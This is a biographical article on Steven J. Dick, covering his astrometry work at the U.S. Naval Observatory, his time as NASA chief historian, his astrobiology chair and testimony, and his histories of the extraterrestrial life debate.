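# Steven J. Dick: astronomer, historian of science and NASA chief historian

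## How did Dick become both an astronomer and a historian of science?

Steven J. Dick (born 1949) is an American astronomer and historian of science. He is best known, as PSW Science's *The 2,120th Meeting of the Society* put it in announcing one of his lectures, as a historian of the extraterrestrial life debate, the long argument over whether anything lives beyond Earth. He spent 24 years at the U.S. Naval Observatory in Washington, first measuring the positions of stars and then writing the institution's history, before he moved to NASA, the American space agency. His main posts, with the dates that Dick gives in his *Vita*, are these:

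- 1979–89: astronomer, U.S. Naval Observatory (in New Zealand 1984–87)
- 1989–2003: historian of science, U.S. Naval Observatory, also in charge of public affairs
- 2003: acting chief of the observatory's Nautical Almanac Office
- 2003–09: chief historian, NASA
- 2011–12: Charles A. Lindbergh Chair in Aerospace History, National Air and Space Museum
- 2013–14: Baruch S. Blumberg NASA/Library of Congress Chair in Astrobiology

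Astrometry, Dick's field at the observatory, is the branch of astronomy that measures the exact positions and motions of stars. Astrobiology is the study of the origin, distribution and future of life in the universe. In *Steven Dick*, an oral history interview for the American Institute of Physics (Phillips, 2020), Dick explained that NASA's biologists worked on exobiology, which dealt mostly with how life begins, while the astronomers of the International Astronomical Union called their version bioastronomy. He said that astrobiology prevailed as the name of a wider discipline only in the mid-1990s. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looks for other civilisations, mostly by listening for radio signals. Dick counts it as part of astrobiology, though at NASA the SETI researchers and the life scientists formed separate communities.

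### Indiana and the thesis

Dick grew up in southwest Indiana, where the skies were dark, and entered Indiana University in 1967 intending to become a professional astronomer. He liked observing better than physics or mathematics, neither of which came easily to him. In a small undergraduate seminar he read *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), by the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii and the American astronomer Carl Sagan, and he remained interested in the question of extraterrestrial life from then on.

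Dick earned his degree in astrophysics in 1971 and had a graduate place in astronomy at Vanderbilt University, but he gave it up. His lecturers and textbooks had taught him what astronomers knew but had seldom explained how they came to know it. He had already taken some courses in Indiana's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, a couple of blocks from the astronomers. Its staff included Richard Westfall, who was working on Isaac Newton; Victor Thoren, a historian of astronomy; and Edward Grant, a specialist in medieval science. Dick earned a master's degree there in 1974 and a doctorate in 1977. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Steven J. Dick* (2013), a biography for a congressional hearing, also dates the doctorate to 1977. Only Dick's *The Life and Times of a Public Historian*, an essay for the History of Science Society, gives 1972, which is almost certainly an error because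 it is two years before his master's.

For his thesis, Dick proposed a history of the extraterrestrial life debate. He had looked for earlier histories and found nothing beyond perhaps a few short articles. Thoren, the natural supervisor, rejected the subject because he thought the debate was not part of science and its history was not worth a historian's effort. The refusal is consistent with Thoren's own work. He was writing a biography of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century Danish observer, and his kind of history dealt with instruments, observations and their accuracy. Speculation about inhabitants of other planets offered none of that, and in the early 1970s the subject was close to taboo among scientists.

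Grant accepted the project at once because he knew that Thoren's second objection was mistaken. Medieval scholars had argued at length over the plurality of worlds, the old idea that there are many worlds, possibly inhabited, besides our own. They wrote in Latin, which Dick had learned as an altar boy and then studied for four years at high school. He and Grant worked through some of the medieval sources together, and he also read works by the astronomer Johannes Kepler that nobody had yet translated into English. Dick's thesis answered Thoren's first objection by arguing that the idea of other worlds had always depended on the physics and cosmology of its day. Cambridge University Press published the thesis in 1982 as *Plurality of Worlds*. By Dick's account, it was the department's first dissertation to become a book. The story of the quarrel also comes only from Dick, who told it more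 than forty years later, and Thoren might have put his objections less bluntly.

### Princeton, and a way into the observatory

Dick's doctorate did not lead to a university post. The job market for historians of science was tight in the 1970s. He interviewed at three or four places, including Harvard, and came second each time. After nine years at Indiana, he was ready to take almost any job. He applied to train as an Air Force pilot, though he had no flying experience, and the Air Force accepted him.

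In 1976 Dick got a telephone call from Bogdan Maglich, a high-energy physicist who ran a privately funded nuclear fusion project in Princeton, unconnected with the university. Maglich also published *Adventures in Experimental Physics*, a journal in which scientists told the stories of their discoveries, and he hired Dick and another young historian, Craig Waff, to work on it. They interviewed physicists such as Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the search for gravitational waves, but Maglich quarrelled with the government reviewers considering his funding request, and the job ended within a year. Dick next became a science editor at Arete, a Princeton firm preparing the *Academic American Encyclopedia*. He commissioned and edited articles there until 1979, and found that he would rather write his own.

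Dick got a job as an astronomer at the Naval Observatory through an old acquaintance. As a graduate student, he had spent a summer at the Smithsonian's museum of history and technology in Washington. While there, he visited the nearby observatory and made friends with Robert Rhynsburger, an astronomer interested in its history. Dick asked the staff to tell him of any opening, and four years later they did. The observatory hired him on the strength of his bachelor's degree and started him at a low federal pay grade, because a doctorate in history did not count toward an astronomer's post.

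### How a transit circle fixes a star

Dick joined the division that ran the transit circles, telescopes that turn only along the north-south line. Observatories around the world used them through most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The one he used most, in Washington, had a six-inch lens. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *The 6-inch Warner & Swasey Transit Circle* describes how it worked.

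The telescope can point only at the meridian, the north-south line through the point directly overhead. The observer tilts it to the height at which a star is due to pass and waits for the Earth's rotation to bring the star into view. As the star crosses a set of wires in the eyepiece, the observer records the reading on a clock that keeps time by the stars. That reading gives the star's right ascension, the celestial equivalent of longitude.

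The tilt of the telescope gives the other coordinate, declination, which corresponds to latitude. For a star that crosses south of the overhead point, the sum is

declination = latitude of the observatory − angle of the star from the overhead point.

Washington lies at about 38.9° north, so a star that crosses 30° south of overhead has a declination of 8.9°. The hard part is reading the angle finely enough. The six-inch instrument had two circles, each with 7,200 divisions, so neighbouring marks were 180 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Observers could reach accuracies near 0.05 arcseconds with transit circles by measuring between the marks, first with microscopes and later with cameras, and by correcting for everything that shifted the result, such as the bending of starlight in the atmosphere, the sag of the telescope and small errors in its alignment. In the programme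 that Dick worked on, they also reversed the instrument on its mounting about once a month to reveal faults peculiar to one orientation, and tried to get at least six good observations of every star.

He learned all this on the job. At Indiana he had learned some astrometry and the statistics of fitting measurements, but nothing about running a transit circle.

### Black Birch

The six-inch telescope in Washington could not see the far southern sky. The observatory had kept its seven-inch transit circle in Argentina from 1969 to 1977 and then brought it home. Hughes, Robinson and colleagues (1986), in *The Seven-Inch Transit Circle and its New Zealand Program*, explained that it had to go south again because the reference system for southern stars had turned out to be worse than astronomers had thought, and because measuring how stars move requires a second set of positions taken years after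 the first. The plan was to run the two telescopes together for ten years and cover the sky from pole to pole, observing some 5,000 fundamental stars (the best-measured ones, which anchor the coordinate grid), 40,000 other reference stars, and the Sun, Moon and planets.

The site was Black Birch, a ridge at about 1,350 metres near Blenheim, on New Zealand's South Island. Dick went out in January 1984 with the first small party and stayed for three years. The team set up the station, with one building for the telescope and another for the computers. *Black Birch Astrometric Observatory* (Robinson, Dick and colleagues, 1986) briefly described the system for other astronomers. Unlike the telescope in Washington, this one ran by remote control. The observer typed in a queue of objects, each with a five-digit number. For each object, the computer calculated where it should appear, allowing for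 refraction, and set the telescope to within about 3 arcseconds. An electronic detector then scanned the image against the wires while other sensors read the circle. The astronomers followed the process from the office on a terminal and three television screens.

The wind was worse than the site tests had suggested. Observing had to stop when it reached a hundred miles an hour, and early on the gusts carried off an office door. The view of Halley's comet, high in the southern sky in 1986, was some compensation. Dick must have spent much of his tour on building and testing, because the Black Birch observations in the programme's final catalogue begin only in 1987, the year he left.

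The station also had opponents. In April 1982 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* reported in *Observatory statement* (on Papers Past) that the New Zealand government had asked the observatory for more information after allegations that the project was mainly military. James Hughes, who had started the programme, came to Wellington to defend it. According to another *Press* report, *U.S. scientist defends planned observatory*, he argued that if Black Birch had to close because its findings could have military uses, so did the University of Canterbury. *Reaching for the stars*, printed in the same paper in 1986, set out the critics' case that new missiles needed a finer grid of star positions, that some of them, such as the Trident, steer by taking a fix on a star, and that this would be the main use of the Black Birch data. The observatory's own briefing papers described strategic uses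 of astrometry. Both sides could have been right about the facts, since one catalogue can serve both astronomers and missile designers. Dick remembered the protests as occasional, though he also recalled that the project nearly moved to Australia.

Hipparcos, an astrometry satellite that the European Space Agency launched in August 1989, overtook Black Birch. A rocket motor failed and left the satellite in the wrong orbit, but engineers rescued the mission and it worked until 1993. Its catalogue, published in 1997, gave positions that Dick puts at 10 to 100 times more accurate than a transit circle's. The U.S. Naval Observatory acknowledges in its departmental history that Hipparcos "effectively obsoleted the transit circles".

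Dick told Phillips that the programme ended up with little scientific value, and that nobody could have known this at the outset. His verdict holds for the stars but is a little harsh on the programme as a whole. Hughes and colleagues already expected the Hipparcos satellite when they wrote up their plan, and wanted their star positions partly as an independent check on it. Instead, according to *The U.S. Naval Observatory pole-to-pole catalog* (2000), the astronomers used the satellite's stars to correct their own measurements and gave up on an independent catalogue. But the more than 737,000 observations also covered the Sun, the planets out to Neptune and thirteen minor planets, and those observations remained useful for predicting orbits, especially those of the outer and minor planets.

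### Historian of the observatory

Dick had been writing history in his spare time since he arrived. Rhynsburger, now his supervisor, encouraged him, and one of the best astronomy libraries in the country was down the hall. Within a year he had published an article on the observatory's early decades in the magazine *Sky & Telescope*. Writing history was not in his job description, so he was careful about how many hours he spent on it.

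One early result concerned time balls. To work out longitude, a ship's captain had to compare local time with the time at a known meridian, which required a reliable clock. Ships' clocks drifted, and an error of one minute could misplace a vessel by up to 15 nautical miles. Ports therefore dropped a large ball down a mast at a fixed time each day so that ships in the harbour could check their clocks. Historians had dated the first working time ball to 1833, at Greenwich. *Who invented the time-ball?*, a newspaper article by Steel from April 1982, describes how Dick and Ian Bartky of the National Bureau of Standards found letters in the U.S. National Archives from Robert Wauchope, a captain in the Royal Navy, to the Secretary of the U.S. Navy. Wauchope had built and tested a time ball at Portsmouth in 1829. The discovery led Dick and Bartky to an 1836 letter in the *Nautical Magazine*, in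 which Wauchope claimed to have had the idea in 1818. That letter had gone unnoticed for almost 150 years, while others, including the Astronomer Royal George Airy, took the credit.

While Dick was in New Zealand, the librarian Brenda Corbin and several astronomers pressed the observatory's superintendent to create a post for a historian. Dick wrote in his essay, and told Phillips, that he became official historian on his return in 1987, but his vita lists him as an astronomer until 1989. Perhaps he began the work in 1987 and received the formal title two years later. He had only a few years of full-time history. Defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the observatory's public affairs officer left, and the managers added that job to his. It took up most of his time, with tours, open houses that drew thousands, a rush of interest when Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter in 1994, and evenings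 when the vice president, whose official residence is on the grounds, wanted to show a guest the telescope. Dick wrote the history in his remaining hours, and it took some 15 years. He researched extraterrestrial life on his own time because it was outside the observatory's mission.

*Sky and Ocean Joined* appeared in 2003, ran to more than 600 pages and won two prizes. It follows the observatory from 1830, when it was a navy depot for charts and instruments, to 2000. Dick sets it within what he calls the national observatory movement, three centuries in which governments funded astronomy for practical purposes such as navigation. The United States joined this movement late. An 1832 law barred the Coast Survey from building a permanent observatory, and the country got its first national one through the navy's depot instead. The middle of the book covers a golden era from 1866 to 1893, when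 the observatory acquired the largest telescope in the world and Asaph Hall used it to discover the moons of Mars.

The twentieth-century part is less flattering. Dick found that the observatory was slow to take up astrophysics and did not make full use of photography, sometimes because its mission and funding limited what it could do. He also found that a dispute over whether the navy or civilians should run it drained its energy early in the century. It later regained its lead in timekeeping, star positions and navigation. Dick was a public affairs officer writing his employer's history, so readers might suspect him of bias, and these chapters are the best evidence against it.

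Reviewers liked the book, apart from its price. Hattendorf (2004), reviewing *Sky and Ocean Joined* for the *Naval War College Review*, praised the story and the writing. Johnston (2005), in another review, noted that most history of science is about revolutions and heroes, whereas Dick presents the observatory's work as "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for the steady work between revolutions, and mostly as data gathering. Two decades later, Dick (2024), in *Introduction to the David H. DeVorkin Special Issue of JAHH*, called much of the observatory's history "hedgehog astronomy". Its staff, who for years included Dick himself, patiently collected measurements, and astronomers elsewhere did most of the astrophysics with them.

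By the spring of 2003 another round of budget cuts had ended the history work, and the observatory made him acting head of its Nautical Almanac Office, which the astronomer Simon Newcomb had run in the nineteenth century. The office calculates where the Sun, Moon, planets and stars will be and publishes the tables for astronomers, sailors and pilots. Satellite navigation had made the navigators' tables look old-fashioned, but the navy kept them as a backup because an enemy can jam satellite signals. Dick did not much enjoy the work. He oversaw the publication of one full cycle of almanacs in six to eight months, and the observatory was about to make his appointment permanent when NASA offered him the post of chief historian.

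## What did he do at NASA and the Library of Congress?

NASA (2003) announced in October 2003 that Dick would be its chief historian and the director of its history office, and he started on 3 November. The post had been empty since July 2002, when Roger Launius left for the National Air and Space Museum. Dick told Phillips that NASA first advertised the job two pay grades above his own, and that federal rules did not let him move up two grades at once. NASA then advertised it again with a lower starting grade, and Dick guessed that it did so to make him eligible.

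He joined NASA nine months after the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. NASA had stopped flying shuttles, and the debate over when to resume came up in several of his early projects.

### How the history office worked

Dick put the office's staff at about five people, depending on whether one counted the three who ran the headquarters archive. The office belonged to the Office of External Relations, which dealt with other government departments and foreign space agencies. NASA had never settled where a historian belonged, and reorganisations kept moving the post. Dick liked External Relations because its managers mostly left him alone and had plenty of money for travel.

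Much of his work was commissioning books. A typical one cost $300,000, which NASA paid over three years. If Dick's budget could not cover a subject, he went to the people who worked on it. For example, he might tell the planetary protection staff, who try to stop spacecraft from carrying microbes between worlds, that hardly anyone knew what they did, and suggest that they pay for a history. The sum was small for them. He then had to advertise the project and choose an author under the same federal purchasing rules that governed parts for the shuttle.

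Dick could pay authors only when they delivered, and many were late. Budget officials would notice the unspent money and take it back, leaving him nothing to pay for the manuscript when it arrived. Dick says in his vita that he oversaw 40 book projects at NASA. He told Phillips that about 40 were still in progress when he left in 2009, so the total may have been higher. At the typical price, 40 books would cost $12 million.

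The office also held a conference nearly every year. Dick could pick a theme, invite speakers from around the world, pay their fares and edit the proceedings. One of the first conferences dealt with critical issues in the history of spaceflight, and later volumes marked 50 years since Sputnik and 50 years of NASA. The agency made its history books free online. Dick also started a programme of grants to scholarly bodies such as the History of Science Society.

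### Four projects

*Risk and Exploration* (2005) contains the proceedings of a symposium that NASA's administrator held in Monterey, California, after the Columbia accident. The speakers included astronauts, mountaineers and deep-sea divers. Some people were saying that shuttles should not fly until they were perfectly safe. One reply at the meeting was that nothing is perfectly safe, so an agency that always put safety first would never launch anything. That leaves the harder question of how much risk is acceptable. Dick had not organised the symposium, but he thought the proceedings close enough to history to publish. He edited them with Keith Cowing, whose website NASA Watch often criticises the agency.

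Dick also began a series of studies on how spaceflight has changed society. In 2013 a congresswoman asked him how to justify space programmes to a sceptical public. He pointed to satellites, which provide navigation, weather forecasts, communications and military reconnaissance, rather than to spin-offs, the inventions with a second use on Earth that defenders of space spending tend to cite. His point about satellites is easy to support, since none of those services could exist without launches. He also said that people wanted to know their place in the universe, but the only evidence he offered was what people had told him on his travels.

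The third project was the English edition of the memoirs of Boris Chertok, who had been deputy to Sergei Korolev. Korolev led the Soviet rocket programme much as Wernher von Braun led the American one. The memoirs filled four volumes in Russian. Asif Siddiqi, a historian at Fordham University, edited the translation, and Chertok added so much material that it was longer than the original. Dick flew to Moscow to celebrate the first volume with Chertok, who was by then in his nineties, along with a crowd of cosmonauts and the American ambassador.

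The fourth was an internal history of NASA administrator Sean O'Keefe's decision to cancel the last shuttle mission to service the Hubble Space Telescope. O'Keefe cancelled it in January 2004 because, after the Columbia disaster, he thought it too dangerous. Hubble's batteries and gyroscopes were wearing out, and without a visit it would have been useless within two or three years. Astronomers and members of Congress protested. O'Keefe asked the history office to write up how he had reached his decision, so Dick interviewed him and the other main figures, including the astronaut John Grunsfeld, and produced a report.

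Michael Griffin, who succeeded O'Keefe in 2005, reinstated the mission in October 2006, once shuttles were flying again. Grunsfeld and the rest of the Atlantis crew repaired the telescope in May 2009, and it was still observing more than 15 years later.

### Can an official historian be independent?

O'Keefe commissioned the Hubble report, was its main witness and headed the agency that paid Dick, who wrote it. This put Dick in a very awkward position as a historian.

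In his essay on public history, Dick argued that access to an institution helps a historian, and that a careful historian can resist the pressure that comes with it. His example was his own work at the Naval Observatory, where he learned how astronomers think by working beside them and had the documents and many of the people close at hand. He believed that his history of the observatory showed "the value of being close to one's subject" without any loss of objectivity or independence.

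The first half of that is convincing, but the second half depends on the case. Dick's history of the observatory is critical in places, but its sharpest criticism concerns people who were long gone. At NASA he was writing about his own boss's most unpopular decision while the row was still going on.

The published books are a better test of the office than the Hubble report. Dick could handle most of them as he chose, he could hire outside authors, and any critic could download the results. NASA's managers also seem to have trusted the office to be fair. They asked it to lead a study of how employees at all ten NASA centres felt about their work, and Dick thought they chose the office because they saw it as objective. But a NASA division that pays for its own history can decline to pay for one that might embarrass it, so any bias in the office's output was probably more in which books were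 never commissioned than in what the published ones said.

### Two chairs

Dick retired from NASA in 2009. In 2011–12 he held the Lindbergh Chair at the National Air and Space Museum, where he studied the history of the idea of cosmic evolution, in which the development of galaxies, stars, planets and life is one long process.

The Blumberg Chair suited him even better. It is named after Baruch Blumberg, a Nobel laureate in medicine and the first director of the NASA Astrobiology Institute, who used to drop in at Dick's NASA office to talk. NASA proposed the chair after Blumberg's death and shares it with the Library of Congress, whose Kluge Center houses visiting scholars. SpaceRef's *David Grinspoon Begins Tenure Nov. 1* gives its purpose as understanding "the interface between astrobiology and human society", and the holder need not do any laboratory science.

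Dick applied to be the first holder of the Library of Congress' astrobiology chair, but the post went to David Grinspoon, a planetary scientist, according to the Library's *David Grinspoon Named the First Chair in Astrobiology* (2012). The next year Dick resubmitted much the same application with a new date. NASA's *New Library of Congress Astrobiology Chair* (2013) reported his selection in May. In the Library's announcement, carried by the website Astrobiology, James Billington, the Librarian of Congress, named him to the chair, and the stated aim was to "help define the key humanistic issues raised by astrobiology". His year in residence began on 1 November 2013, according to NASA's *New Library of Congress Chair in Astrobiology Starts Today* (2013). His office overlooked the Supreme Court, and he could order any book in the building. He found it hard to stop reading and start writing.

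The chair required Dick to hold a conference. In September 2014 he held one on how the world should prepare for the discovery of life elsewhere, and invited philosophers, anthropologists and others from several countries. UFO enthusiasts also wanted to attend. Edgar Mitchell, who had walked on the Moon, telephoned to ask why Dick had left UFOs out. SETI researchers had for years avoided being associated with UFOs, partly because it made raising money harder.

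*The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015) collects papers from the conference, and *Astrobiology, Discovery, and Societal Impact* (2018) is Dick's own account. One of his main points is that the effects of finding life depend on whether it is microbial or intelligent, and on whether people meet it directly or only detect it from afar, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen without specifying the kind of discovery.

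A few cases show why:

- **Microbes in a sample from Mars.** The first worry would be contamination, since a single harmful organism could endanger life on Earth.
- **A gas in the air of a distant planet.** Nobody would be in danger, but the gas might not show whether bacteria or intelligent beings had produced it.
- **A radio signal.** Governments and scientists would have to decide who should announce it and whether to reply.

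The importance of finding even microbes on Mars would depend on whether life had started there independently. Dick heard the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argue this in December 1996, when Vice President Al Gore gathered scientists, theologians and journalists to discuss ALH84001, a Martian meteorite in which a NASA team thought it had found tiny fossils. Gore had asked Gould for the smallest implication of the find. If life had started separately on two neighbouring planets, that would suggest that it starts easily. If one planet had seeded the other, we would learn much less from the find about the rest of the universe. Most scientists now think that the "fossils" were not biological.

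Dick uses science fiction to think through such cases, and the 2018 book has a chart that sorts novels by the kind of contact they describe. Some people ask why anyone should plan for aliens when there are so many problems on Earth. He answers that this is ordinary contingency planning for an event that is unlikely but would matter a lot. His argument is persuasive for the Mars sample, where a mistake could be irreversible, but less so for a faint gas on a distant planet. Dick himself expects most discoveries to take years of argument, as the Martian meteorite did, which would leave time to think after the first evidence came in.

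### Testimony to Congress

On 4 December 2013, a month into his year at the Library, Dick testified before the House science committee. The other witnesses were Mary Voytek, NASA's senior scientist for astrobiology, and Sara Seager of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studies planets around other stars. NASA's *The Search for Biosignatures in Our Solar System and Beyond* (2014) explained that the hearing was meant to inform members, not to make policy.

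Dick spent most of his time on recent discoveries: more than a thousand confirmed planets around other stars, signs of past water on Mars, and microbes on Earth that live in near-boiling springs or kilometres underground. His only real request was that NASA fund SETI again. Congress had ended the agency's SETI programme in 1993, about a year after it began observing. According to *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025), Senator Richard Bryan promised to "end the Great Martian Chase at the taxpayers' expense". Dick was not a neutral witness on this, since NASA had employed him as the programme's historian in 1992–93.

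In his written statement, *Testimony of Dr. Steven J. Dick* (2013), Dick argued that the searches for microbes and for intelligence are parts of one research problem, which NASA had artificially separated. He thought the public would support a new programme, which would also let researchers study what intelligence and culture might be like elsewhere. In his spoken testimony, he added that no sign of life could matter more than a radio signal from another civilisation.

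According to the U.S. House of Representatives record of the hearing, Dick told the chairman, Lamar Smith, that no rule stopped NASA from funding SETI, but the agency remembered that Congress had disapproved. He thought that even a little money, or just a sign of support from Congress, would help. Smith replied that there was more interest now that astronomers had found so many planets.

Dick wanted to bring SETI back into astrobiology, but astrobiologists had gained respectability partly by keeping away from it. Seager's testimony illustrates this. When a member asked what might win more support for the search for Earth-like planets, she said that scientists had to make clear that theirs was a legitimate field and that they were not "searching for aliens or looking for UFOs". She was not answering Dick, and she may have had no objection to SETI.

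Members also asked the witnesses whether they believed there was life elsewhere, and all three said yes. Dick expected microbes to be much more common than intelligent life. He pointed out that if only one star in a billion had life, the galaxy would still have about 400 inhabited planets. Asked what would happen after a discovery, he said that protocols for a signal from an intelligent source had already gone through the United Nations. Under them, scientists would confirm the signal first and then tell everybody.

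### NASA, SETI and astrobiology in 2026

Dick did not get what he asked for. Genetic Literacy Project's *After 25 years, will Congress revive NASA's Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)?* (2018) reported that a House bill that year recommended spending $10 million a year for two years on the search for technosignatures, or signs of technology such as radio transmissions. NASA has spent far less than that. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) counts 11 NASA grants for technosignatures between 1994 and 2024, totaling about $4.2 million, or 0.0007% of the agency's funding over those years once both sums are adjusted for inflation. In 2022 NASA also narrowed the scope of its grants for exoplanet research, which left SETI researchers with fewer places to apply.

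Astrobiology as a whole has received around $65 million a year. NASA's 2015 astrobiology strategy excluded traditional SETI and noted that private donors were funding it well. *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* calls this reasoning circular, since SETI depends on donors only because the government stopped funding it. *SETI Post-Detection Futures* (2025) urges NASA to support technosignature research across its divisions, which is close to what Dick wanted in 2013.

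The largest private search for extraterrestrial intelligence is Breakthrough Listen, which began in 2015 with a promise of $100 million over ten years, more than 20 times what NASA gave in three decades. According to a review summarised in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (Cowing, 2026), the project started by recording signals from thousands of nearby stars. Since 2023 it has mostly analysed data that radio telescopes collect while observing for other astronomers. Dick told Phillips in 2020 that the project gave NASA a reason not to spend much of its own money, and he predicted that the agency would quickly provide funding if Breakthrough Listen found something.

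Astrobiology's position at NASA became uncertain in the autumn of 2026. Cowing (2026), in *NASA Is Forfeiting Its Global Astrobiology Leadership*, complained that the agency was spreading the subject across all its science programmes, so that it would become just one more thing that missions do. When asked on 26 October whether NASA was going to cancel astrobiology, Nicky Fox, the agency's head of science, answered "No, absolutely not" (Cowing, 2026, *NASA Comments On The Future Of Astrobiology*). She said NASA had merged its exobiology grants with others into a single programme, Solar System Science, to make applying simpler. A separate programme for large astrobiology teams would continue and soon invite new proposals.

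Fox and Cowing can both be right, because NASA can keep paying for the research while the field loses its own grant programme and some of its visibility. Cowing, Dick's former co-editor, has campaigned for the field since the 1990s and is inclined to see the worst. But he has a point about the timing, since NASA reorganised the grants before publishing the new astrobiology strategy it has spent several years preparing, which is due in December 2026.

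## What do his main books argue, and how have they been received?

In *Plurality of Worlds* (1982), the book version of his thesis, Dick argues that people's ideas about other worlds followed from their ideas about the universe as a whole. He summarised the history for Phillips. The Greek atomists believed that infinitely many atoms moved through infinite space, so the collisions that had produced our world must have produced others. Aristotle's physics allowed only one world. In the sixteenth century, Copernicus made the Earth a planet, which meant that the planets might be like the Earth. In the seventeenth, Descartes proposed that other stars had their own planetary systems. After Newton, writers on religion took a universe full of worlds as a sign of God's magnificence.

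### Why Aristotle allowed only one world

In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle starts from the premise that earth naturally moves down to the centre of the universe and fire moves up to its edge. If there were a second world with its own centre, its earth and fire would have to behave like ours, or it would be a world only in name. Each element has a single natural destination, so the second world's earth would move toward our centre. But it would then be rising away from its own centre, and earth cannot naturally rise. Aristotle concludes that there is only one centre, and so only one world.

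Aristotle considered two objections to his argument against other worlds. The first was that each lump of earth might move towards the centre of whichever world it is in. He replied that all lumps of earth are alike, so nothing about them could send some to one centre and some to another. The second was that a lump's motion might depend on its distance from each centre. He thought it unreasonable that a thing's nature should depend on how far away it was. But under Newton's law of gravity, the pull between two bodies weakens with distance, and a stone near Mars falls to Mars. Aristotle's argument therefore failed under the new physics, which is the kind of connection Dick has in mind.

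One difficulty with Dick's history is that it joins two different questions, because the meaning of "world" changed, as he himself describes. Aristotle used the word to mean a whole cosmos, with an Earth in the middle and stars around it, but after Copernicus it came to mean a planet. Aristotle's proof that there is only one world therefore did not, by itself, rule out people on the Moon.

In *The Challenging History of Other Earths*, Graney (2023) gives examples that fit Dick's argument less well. Astronomers of Johannes Kepler's time thought that most stars looked like discs at least one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) across. In 1610 Kepler imagined merging 1,000 of these discs into one. Because area grows with the square of width, it would be √1,000, or about 32, arcminutes across, roughly the width of the Sun. Yet the stars together give far less light than the Sun, so Kepler concluded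 that they could not be suns. In the eighteenth century Jacques Cassini, of the Paris Observatory, measured Sirius through a telescope at 5 arcseconds, which still made it far too big to be a sun. Both men were wrong because the discs were optical effects, which scientists did not fully understand until the nineteenth century.

The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle popularized the idea of other suns with their own planets in a 1686 book. John Hill, an English author, accepted Cassini's measurements in 1754 but still believed in other suns, partly because he thought such a universe did its Creator more credit. Graney thinks that politics and religion did more than science to popularize the idea of other worlds.

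He may be right about why people held on to the idea. Dick's account better explains where it came from, since Fontenelle took his planetary systems from Descartes' physics. Dick also gives theology a role, so they disagree mostly about how large that role was.

### The twentieth century

*Plurality of Worlds* ends in the mid-eighteenth century. Michael Crowe, a historian at Notre Dame who corresponded with Dick, was already working on the next period. His 1986 book runs from the philosopher Immanuel Kant to Percival Lowell, the American astronomer who thought he saw canals on Mars. Dick covered the twentieth century in *The Biological Universe* (1996), and he and Crowe call the three books the Cambridge trilogy, after their publisher.

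Karl Guthke, a cultural historian at Harvard, wrote about the same debate from a more literary perspective. Dick stays closer to the science, though *The Biological Universe* has chapters on science fiction and on UFOs, which he treats mainly as a social and psychological phenomenon. He also insists on detail. Reviewing George Basalla's *Civilized Life in the Universe*, Dick (2007) complained that it was much less detailed than Crowe's book or his own.

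*The Biological Universe* mainly argues that belief in extraterrestrial intelligence amounts to a world view, which Dick (1996) calls a "biophysical cosmology". In a purely physical universe, cosmic evolution usually ends with planets, stars and galaxies, while in a biological universe it usually goes on to produce life and minds. In a later lecture, *Cosmic Evolution*, Dick compared choosing between these two views to choosing between an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred system in Galileo's day, and said that astrobiology would settle the question.

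He also argues that the search for life is as empirical as astronomy or geology. Ronald Bracewell's review of the book, *The changing face of ET* (Times Higher Education, 1998), gives some of the best examples. In 1903 Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued that we are alone. In the 1920s the physicist James Jeans gave this view some support with his theory that the planets came from a collision between the Sun and a passing star. Stars hardly ever collide, so planets would be extremely rare. Opinion later swung back. Dick's book also lays Lowell's drawings of Martian canals over photographs that a Mariner spacecraft took in 1971, which show no canals.

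Some astronomers had only an analogy to support the idea of life beyond Earth. In his chapter of *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), which he edited with Mark Lupisella, Dick quotes W. W. Campbell, an astronomer who strongly opposed the claim that Mars had canals. Campbell reasoned that if the same materials and laws exist throughout the universe, life probably does too.

Observation can settle only some of the questions in this debate. It could settle whether Mars had canals, and it has settled whether other stars have planets. But no search could show that there is no life anywhere, since there would always be more places to look. In his October 2000 lecture *The Extraterrestrial Life Debate*, Dick accepted that there was still no scientific evidence for a biological universe.

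In the same lecture he discussed the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

In the Drake equation, N is the number of civilisations able to communicate. R* is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the number of Earth-like worlds in each planetary system. The next three terms are the fractions of those worlds that develop life, then intelligence, then communications technology, and L is how long such a civilisation lasts. Astronomers have data for only the first few terms. Dick thought the equation was more useful for thinking about the problem than for calculating an answer.

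Dick predicted that finding intelligent extraterrestrial life would affect society much as Copernicus's theory had, slowly but deeply, with trouble for theology. By contrast, the discovery of the Sun's place in the galaxy in the early twentieth century caused little fuss, because no institution felt threatened. The comparison with Copernicus is plausible, but Dick also said that most people already seemed to believe in extraterrestrial life, which should soften the shock.

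### NASA's science of life

*The Living Universe* (Dick and Strick, 2004) tells how NASA's exobiology programme grew into astrobiology. It shows how research on the origin of life became tied to the search for life on other planets and for extraterrestrial intelligence. Dick wrote most of the astronomical chapters, and James Strick, a historian of biology, wrote most of the biological ones.

NASA's internal politics helped astrobiology. In the mid-1990s a NASA review criticised the agency's Ames Research Center, in California, for working in many fields without specialising in any, and there was talk of closing it. Astrobiology needed astronomers, biologists and space scientists, and Ames had them all, so its breadth became a reason to keep it open.

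In *Books*, a list on his website, Dick says that NASA's programme "directly supported or indirectly spun off" several breakthroughs, including the discovery of the archaea, a domain of microbes, and the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. "Indirectly" could cover very loose connections, and NASA had paid for part of the research behind *The Living Universe*. This did not bother Mortimer, who, in *Book Review The Living Universe*, found the book well laid out and mostly free of jargon.

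### From historian to participant

Dick's first official work for NASA came from John Billingham, the physician who headed its SETI programme. Before the radio search began in 1992, Billingham wanted to know how a successful search would affect society. NASA held workshops on the question in Santa Cruz, California, in 1991–92. The roughly 20 participants included Dick, Guthke, Drake, the anthropologist Ben Finney and Michael Michaud of the State Department. Dick soon began publishing articles on the subject.

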